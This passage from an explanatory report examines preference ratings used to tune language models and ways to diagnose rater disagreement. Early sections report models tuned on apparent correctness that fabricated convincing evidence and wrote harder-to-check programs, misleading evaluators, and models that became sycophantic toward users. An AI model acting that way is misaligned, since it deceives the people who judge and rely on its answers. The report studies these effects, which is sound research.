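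Wen and colleagues tuned the reading model once with a reward model trained on Arena votes and once with one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest available tests. They chose this reward because their evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after tuning | Wrong outputs approved, before and after tuning |
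|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. With the second reading reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. They spent the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after tuning, and they spent slightly longer on programs after tuning, so carelessness does not explain the change.

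The tuned reading model gave more consistent arguments for its wrong answers and more convincing fabricated evidence. In one case it produced made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The tuned programming model wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

When Wen and colleagues tuned models on whether the output was actually correct, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often. The harm therefore came from rewarding apparent correctness, not from reinforcement learning itself. The programming result is only indirect evidence about human ratings, because its reward didn't use any. The reading results are more relevant to questions that no program can check, although the models were small and the evaluators had little time.

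### Length and formatting

A shared preference for length can influence tuning in the same way. Wen and colleagues cite Singhal and colleagues (2023), who used a reward model trained on users' upvotes at Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The tuned model wrote long responses of lower quality. NVIDIA's Llama model also wrote longer responses after tuning, but that alone is not evidence of the same effect, because some of them may have been more useful.

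Formatting could have a similar effect. Under the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines, raters should consider formatting before clarity, which is sensible for the photosynthesis pair. But a reward model trained on many such choices might also score a numbered list above a single sentence when the sentence would be enough.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes agreement with the user as a subtler version of the length problem, since in both cases the reward model scores a feature that often accompanies helpfulness rather than helpfulness itself. Length is easier to correct because a program can count words and a developer can reduce the reward for each extra one. A penalty for agreement should apply only when the user is wrong, so the developer has to know which of the user's claims are false.

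### Raters' temporary states

Agreement, confidence and length are features of the responses, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that a rater's temporary state, such as stress or exhaustion, could also bias the ratings. Companies that supply raters may move the same people between comparing responses and labelling disturbing material. Someone who has spent hours labelling violent content might then prefer a response that offers immediate, intense emotional comfort.

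States such as strain would act like random noise if they varied independently between raters and pushed judgments in different directions. But suppose rested raters choose the comforting response 50% of the time, strained raters choose it 70% of the time, and each group provides half the ratings. Raters then choose the comforting response 60% of the time overall, and the reward model scores it about 0.4 higher than the alternative. Measures of agreement between raters would not reveal the cause, since the judgments of people working under the same conditions would tend to shift together.

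This is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk define the bias, state five testable predictions and plan a pilot study of public models, but they report no measurements of raters. Most public evidence of psychological strain concerns content moderators, and much less concerns people who compare responses. The study that retested preferences after three days did not link changed verdicts to stress or fatigue. Testing the hypothesis would require records of when each person worked and what they had labelled beforehand, which public datasets rarely include.

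### Tuning that helped despite imperfect ratings

Biased or inconsistent ratings can still improve a model. In *PRISM-X*, tuning on pooled ratings raised the model's scores even though people's tastes often differed. Anthropic also trained the reward model for Claude 2 partly on its early helpfulness data, even though the crowd workers had agreed poorly with the company's researchers in one sample and the data favoured responses that agreed with the user.

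Sharma and colleagues tested that reward model by using it to pick the best of up to 32 responses. When there were more responses to pick from, the selected ones were less likely to repeat a user's wrong answer or a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. For these behaviours, the reward for truthfulness and other good qualities outweighed the reward for agreeing with the user.

The same reward model could also do harm. During its reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to adjust its feedback to what they wanted to hear. Sharma and colleagues built another version of the reward model by adding a request for truthful answers to each conversation it scored. The responses selected with this version were consistently less sycophantic than those selected with the original. Selection with the original had improved the responses, but by less than a better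 reward would have.

More recent models vary widely in sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 of them, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, 3,298 messages written to invite sycophantic agreement. The rate of wrongful agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models. Adding a short profile of the user raised the rate by 7 percentage points on average, by 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini, and by only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus. Developers can therefore nearly eliminate this behaviour, at least on such tests. The comparison does not show whether the most resistant models had better human ratings, other kinds of feedback or specific training against sycophancy.

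## How to find out why raters disagree

A developer who measures a kappa of 0.46 could retrain the raters, rewrite the guidelines or leave the votes alone. The four views of disagreement lead to different responses, and kappa cannot show which response is right, because very different datasets can have the same kappa.

### Three datasets with a kappa of 0.46

Imagine three sets of preference pairs, in which the software shows the responses in random order:

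- In the error dataset, every pair has a better response, and each rater independently picks the wrong one 16% of the time.
- In the tie dataset, 54% of pairs contain two equally good responses, and raters toss a coin. They all agree on the other 46%.
- In the taste dataset, raters also agree on 46% of pairs. On the remaining 54%, half of them prefer one response, half prefer the other, and nobody ever changes their mind.

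Two raters agree on 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of pairs in the error dataset. In the other two datasets, they agree on 46% of pairs plus half of the remaining 54%, which is also 73%, and kappa is 0.46 in all three.

Collecting a third vote on each pair would not help. All three datasets would show about 60% unanimous votes and 40% two-to-one splits, because the pattern of three votes depends only on how often two raters agree. Four votes begin to show a difference, with even splits on 11% of pairs in the error dataset and 20% in the others. Ten votes make it obvious:

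| Vote | Error dataset | Tie and taste datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 17% | 46% |
| 9–1 | 33% | 1% |
| 8–2 | 29% | 5% |
| 7–3 | 15% | 13% |
| 6–4 | 5% | 22% |
| 5–5 | 1% | 13% |

Random errors produce many votes with one or two dissenters, while ties between responses and differences in taste produce mostly unanimous votes and near-even splits. Fifty pairs would usually be enough to see the difference, because about 17 would split nine to one in the dataset with random errors and at most one or two would in the others.

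To tell ties from differences in taste, the developer can have the same raters judge the same pairs again. Raters in the tie dataset will repeat their verdict on 73% of pairs, and those in the taste dataset on all of them. Self-agreement is also 73% in the error dataset, so the developer needs both measurements.

Real datasets mix these causes. If a is the agreement between two raters and s is a rater's agreement with themselves, the variance in balanced A-or-B verdicts divides into three shares:

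- raters' common view of the pair: 2a − 1
- each rater's own lasting view: 2(s − a)
- changes from one occasion to the next: 2(1 − s)

With 73% agreement between raters and 85% self-agreement, the shares are 46%, 24% and 30%. A pilot in which ten people each judge the same 100 pairs, then judge 30 of them again a week later, needs 1,300 verdicts. Lambert says most human preferences cost $1 to $10 each, so the pilot would cost $1,300 to $13,000.

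### What repeated items miss

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers should routinely measure whether raters agree with their own earlier answers, as well as with each other. Researchers rarely do this for AI preferences, and the retests described earlier are few and small. A good retest hides repeated pairs among new ones, leaves enough time for people to forget their answers, and swaps the left and right responses. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend checking with reworded prompts that mean the same thing, which can reveal preferences that depend on the wording.

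A rater who rates the same response consistently may be repeating a mistake rather than expressing a legitimate preference. For example, someone who wrongly believes that plants photosynthesise only at noon will reject the correct answer every time. Repeat ratings also won't reveal that raters interpret "helpful" differently if each rater applies their own interpretation consistently.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest studying such differences in reading through interviews and differential item functioning, a method from educational testing that looks for groups of people who judge most items alike but differ systematically on one kind. If two groups agree about coding answers but disagree about replies to distressed users, they may understand "helpful" differently in those conversations, or they may understand it the same way but want different things. The analyst still has to ask them which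 it is. A developer could also replace the single question with separate ones about information, support and practical use.

### Tie options, strength ratings and reasons

Adding a tie option takes less work than a retest. Raters would probably call about 54% of pairs ties in the tie dataset and few in the taste dataset. But some people use ties to avoid a difficult choice, and others invent a preference without noticing that they have none. The label can also be ambiguous. In the rating scale that Afsharrad and colleagues analyse, the middle level can mean either that the responses seem about equal or that the rater is unsure. Separate buttons would distinguish near-equal responses from questions that a rater lacks the knowledge to judge.

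According to Huang and colleagues, MultiPref's raters said they were "absolutely confident" in 69% of their judgments and "fairly confident" in 27%. They reported low confidence or a random guess in only 4%, yet they disagreed on 39% of the pairs by the count given earlier. Conscious guessing therefore explains little of the disagreement, though confident raters can still be wrong.

Strength ratings help separate indifference from conflict. When two raters prefer different responses, two ratings of "slightly better" suggest that the responses are close in quality, while two ratings of "much better" suggest a serious mistake or a real difference in what the raters want. However, raters use these labels differently. The models of Afsharrad and colleagues learn what each level means from the data and predict the recorded level to within one step about 85% of the time, but they assume that the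 reward gap between two responses is the same for every rater.

Written reasons can show why someone chose a response. The most thorough test of this used a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) analyses VariErr, a dataset in which four people labelled 500 items and explained each label. Two months later, the same four people judged all the labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. A rater who rejected their own earlier label had probably made a mistake, while one who still accepted a label that others rejected more likely interpreted the item differently.

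On items the researchers classed as ambiguous, the odds that a label differed from the consensus were nine times as high as on other items, but the odds that the rater later rejected their own label were about a third lower. This suggests that many of the disagreements were not careless mistakes. The ninefold difference is partly circular, because the researchers used the labels to decide which items were ambiguous. Rereading their own sensible explanation may also persuade raters to accept a label again, so this test is easier to pass than one that asks them to judge the item afresh.

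*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) also reports personal patterns in the same data. One rater chose "neutral" most often and another chose "contradiction" most often, and their explanations differed in length and in their use of hedges and quotations. But a stable writing style doesn't mean that a rater has stable preferences, and the swapped-choice experiment showed that people can write plausible reasons for a response they had rejected.

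### Revising the guidelines on a fixed sample

If unclear guidelines cause the disagreement, better ones should raise agreement on the same pairs. To test this, a developer can recruit new raters, give half of them the old guidelines and the other half the revised ones, and have both groups rate the same random sample of pairs. The developer can then compare the level of agreement within each group. If the same people rated the pairs twice, the developer couldn't separate the effect of the guidelines from the effects of practice and memory.

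The choice of sample also matters when raters score texts a second time. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), raters scored how subjective texts were, and two of them later rescored a subset. Their scores had correlated weakly the first time, but the second time the correlation was 0.678, higher than either rater's correlation with their own earlier scores. Both may have moved towards a common standard. However, the subset included many texts chosen because the raters had disagreed about them. Some of those disagreements would have been chance slips, and agreement on such texts tends to rise in a second round even if nothing else changes.

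Even in a well-run test, higher agreement does not show that the old disagreement was error. If the contested responses differed in length and the new guidelines told raters to choose the shorter of two correct answers, agreement would become nearly perfect in both the tie dataset and the taste dataset. But the rule would replace random choices with an arbitrary convention in the tie dataset, and override the preference of half the raters in the taste dataset. Asking raters for their reasons before revising the guidelines can help show whether they misread an instruction or understood it and wanted something else.

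### Variance components

The three shares calculated above are a simple case of variance components, a statistical method that divides the variation in ratings among its sources. For scores on single responses, a common model is

score = overall average + item effect + rater effect + item-by-rater effect + residual

The item effect is how highly raters in general rate the response. The rater effect is a person's general strictness, and the item-by-rater effect is that person's lasting reaction to that particular response. The residual contains everything else, including slips. If each rater judges each response only once, an analyst cannot separate the item-by-rater effect from the residual.

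A single round of verdicts would give the same variance split in all three imaginary datasets, with 46% due to the pair and 54% to the residual. After a second round, the 54% in the taste dataset would count as an item-by-rater effect instead. The error and tie datasets would still look identical, so variance components do not replace the ten-vote test.

In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) applied such an analysis to three Bangla speakers' ratings of emoji summaries that eight AI models had written for 290 sentences. Differences in the raters' general strictness accounted for 29.1% of the random variation, their reactions to particular sentences for 22.9%, the sentences themselves for 7.3% and the residual for 32.6%. The three raters' average scores ranged from 2.86 to 4.35 out of 5. An ordinary analysis found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of models,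 but none remained significant once Sadab and Sakhawat treated the raters as a sample from a larger population.

More sentences would not have solved the problem. Averaging over sentences reduces the effect of occasional mistakes, but a rater's preference for particular models averages out only with more raters. They estimate that a ranking with a reliability of 0.8 would need 27 raters, and that with three raters, no number of sentences would be enough. The earlier case for buying more pairs with one vote each therefore holds only if many different people supply the votes.

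The size of a component also doesn't show what caused it, so Sadab and Sakhawat related each rater's scores to the number of emojis. Each extra emoji raised one rater's score by 0.33 points and another's by 0.09, while the third showed no clear preference. A developer could do the same with response length in a preference dataset.

For preference pairs, the result depends on how the analyst codes the verdicts. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) coded them by whether a person preferred the story from a reasoning model. Differences between raters exceeded differences between pairs in 12 of 18 analyses, which means that some people generally liked the reasoning models' stories more than others did. If the analysts had coded the same verdicts as left or right, with the order randomised, this difference would have moved from the rater effect to the item-by-rater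 effect, which can be measured only if the same rater judges the same pair more than once.

The method also needs raters to judge overlapping sets of items. Chew and colleagues warn that with few raters, few repeats or little overlap, an analysis can attribute variation to the wrong source. This warning applies to their own study, which has only four raters, too few to estimate precisely how much raters differ. They conclude that lasting differences between raters explain the VariErr data better than a single correct answer does, but acknowledge that expertise or shared shortcuts could produce the same pattern.

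### The Dawid-Skene model

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating raters' errors without knowing the correct answers. It gives each rater a table of probabilities, called a confusion matrix. One entry might be the chance that this rater calls a pair a tie when response A is really better. If the verdicts are independent once the correct answer is fixed, then

P(correct answer is t, given the votes) ∝ P(t) × P(rater 1's vote, given t) × P(rater 2's vote, given t) × …

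An analyst estimates the answers and the tables in turn until both settle, the procedure described earlier for working out which raters to trust.

A table of how often a rater gives each verdict contains more information than an accuracy score. Suppose that when A is better, a cautious rater says A 45% of the time, tie 50% and B 5%, while a bolder rater says A 75%, tie 10% and B 15%, and that these rates are mirrored when B is better. The cautious rater picks the better response less often, but their vote for A is stronger evidence, because it multiplies the odds that A rather than B is better by 9, compared with 5 for the bolder rater.

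The model suits the error dataset, where every pair has one correct answer and errors are independent. On the tie dataset, it would treat random choices as evidence that one response is better, unless the analyst included "tie" as a possible correct answer. It performs worst when raters have lasting differences in taste. Suppose that on the contested 54% of pairs in the taste dataset, 80% of raters prefer the detailed response and 20% prefer the brief one. The model will usually treat the majority's choice as correct. Raters in the minority will then match the "correct" answer on only the other 46% of pairs, so they will seem no more accurate than people choosing at random, even if they rated carefully.

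Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, found this problem in simulations with 150 raters, a fifth of whom belonged to a minority group. As the groups disagreed on more items, Dawid-Skene and similar models still recovered the majority's labels but fewer of the minority's. The researchers' model, NUTMEG, estimates a separate correct answer for each group. It recovered the minority's labels more accurately than the other models, with no significant loss of accuracy on the majority's. Its estimates of raters' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a related model that assumes one correct answer per item.

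The simulation gave NUTMEG an advantage because the artificial raters in each group shared one opinion, as the model assumes. A developer also has to know the groups in advance. Preferences about helpfulness may not follow nationality or age, and the same person may want a detailed answer about biology but a short one about cooking.

### Weighting pairs by the reliability of raters

The method of Huang and colleagues, introduced under the rater-error view, builds on Dawid-Skene. It averages the correct-answer entries in each rater's table to get a reliability score, and uses the scores to measure how strongly reliable raters agree on a pair. If p is the reliability-weighted share of votes for one response, leaving out ties, the consistency of the pair is

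s = 1 + p × log₂(p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The score s is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. At the default setting, the training weight is (1 + tanh(s)) / 2. With four equally reliable raters, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, a three-to-one split gets 0.59 and an even split gets 0.50. Contested pairs therefore keep more than half the weight of unanimous ones, unless the method classes them as ties and drops them.

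The method drops pairs it classes as ties, and it finds many more of them than ordinary voting does. The share of ties rose from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. When the Llama model was trained with DPO on MultiPref, dropping ties and re-estimating the winners accounted for about 70% of its gain in length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2, and the weights accounted for the rest.

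On HelpSteer2, ordinary DPO lowered the same score from 30.3% to 28.8%, while the new method raised it to 31.8%. The largest gains came with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no copy of the starting model. The new method raised Llama's Arena-Hard score from 6.1% to 26.1%, but the untuned model had scored 36.9%, so the method reversed only part of the drop caused by SimPO training.

Huang and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters and trained only small sets of added weights, so the results may not carry over to larger models. They also found that most raters with very low reliability scores in MultiPref had rated few pairs. More fundamentally, the method assumes that each pair has one true preference, so it would drop or give less weight to an evenly split pair whether the raters had chosen at random or held firm, opposite views.

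Weighting raters by how consistently they repeat their own answers avoids penalising unusual tastes. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of how robots should behave around people, shows participants 20 of its 1,800 scenarios twice and gives more weight to those who answer consistently. For preference pairs, 20 repeats would be too few to rank individual raters, because someone who repeats 80% of their verdicts in the long run would usually repeat anywhere from 13 to 19 of the 20. The approach would also give full weight to someone who always picks the longer response.

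### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Pattern | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Most votes are lopsided, and raters often change their own verdicts | Random slips | More time and better tools for checking, or more pairs |
| A few raters differ from the rest, and fact-checking shows they are wrong | Lack of skill or a misread rule | Retrain those raters |
| Votes split, and reasons cite different readings of one instruction | Unclear guidelines | Rewrite the guidelines and test them on new raters |
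| Votes split, raters change their verdicts, and many choose a tie when they can | Nearly equal responses | Record a tie or drop the pair |
| Votes split, raters repeat their verdicts, and reasons describe different wishes | Lasting tastes | Keep the vote split |
| Raters also show the same preference across many prompts | Predictable tastes | Personalise |

Retraining raters who disagree with their colleagues helps only if someone has checked that they are wrong, because raters can agree and still be inaccurate. When raters disagree because they imagine different users, adding the missing context may work better than writing new guidelines.

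Whether to drop near-tied pairs depends on how they will be used. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) points out that they may be usable for training, where noise averages out, but make poor test items because benchmark scoring assumes each label is correct.

Keeping the vote split requires a reward model that predicts a spread of opinion, such as the mean-and-spread model described earlier. Personalising is more demanding because the assistant must learn a new user's tastes from few examples. *PRISM-X* found only a modest gain from personalisation.

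The table doesn't cover mistakes that all the raters share. Such a mistake produces unanimous votes and perfect self-agreement, and the Dawid-Skene model would estimate that these raters are highly reliable. Finding it takes evidence from outside the group, such as careful fact-checking or ratings from people with different training and working conditions.
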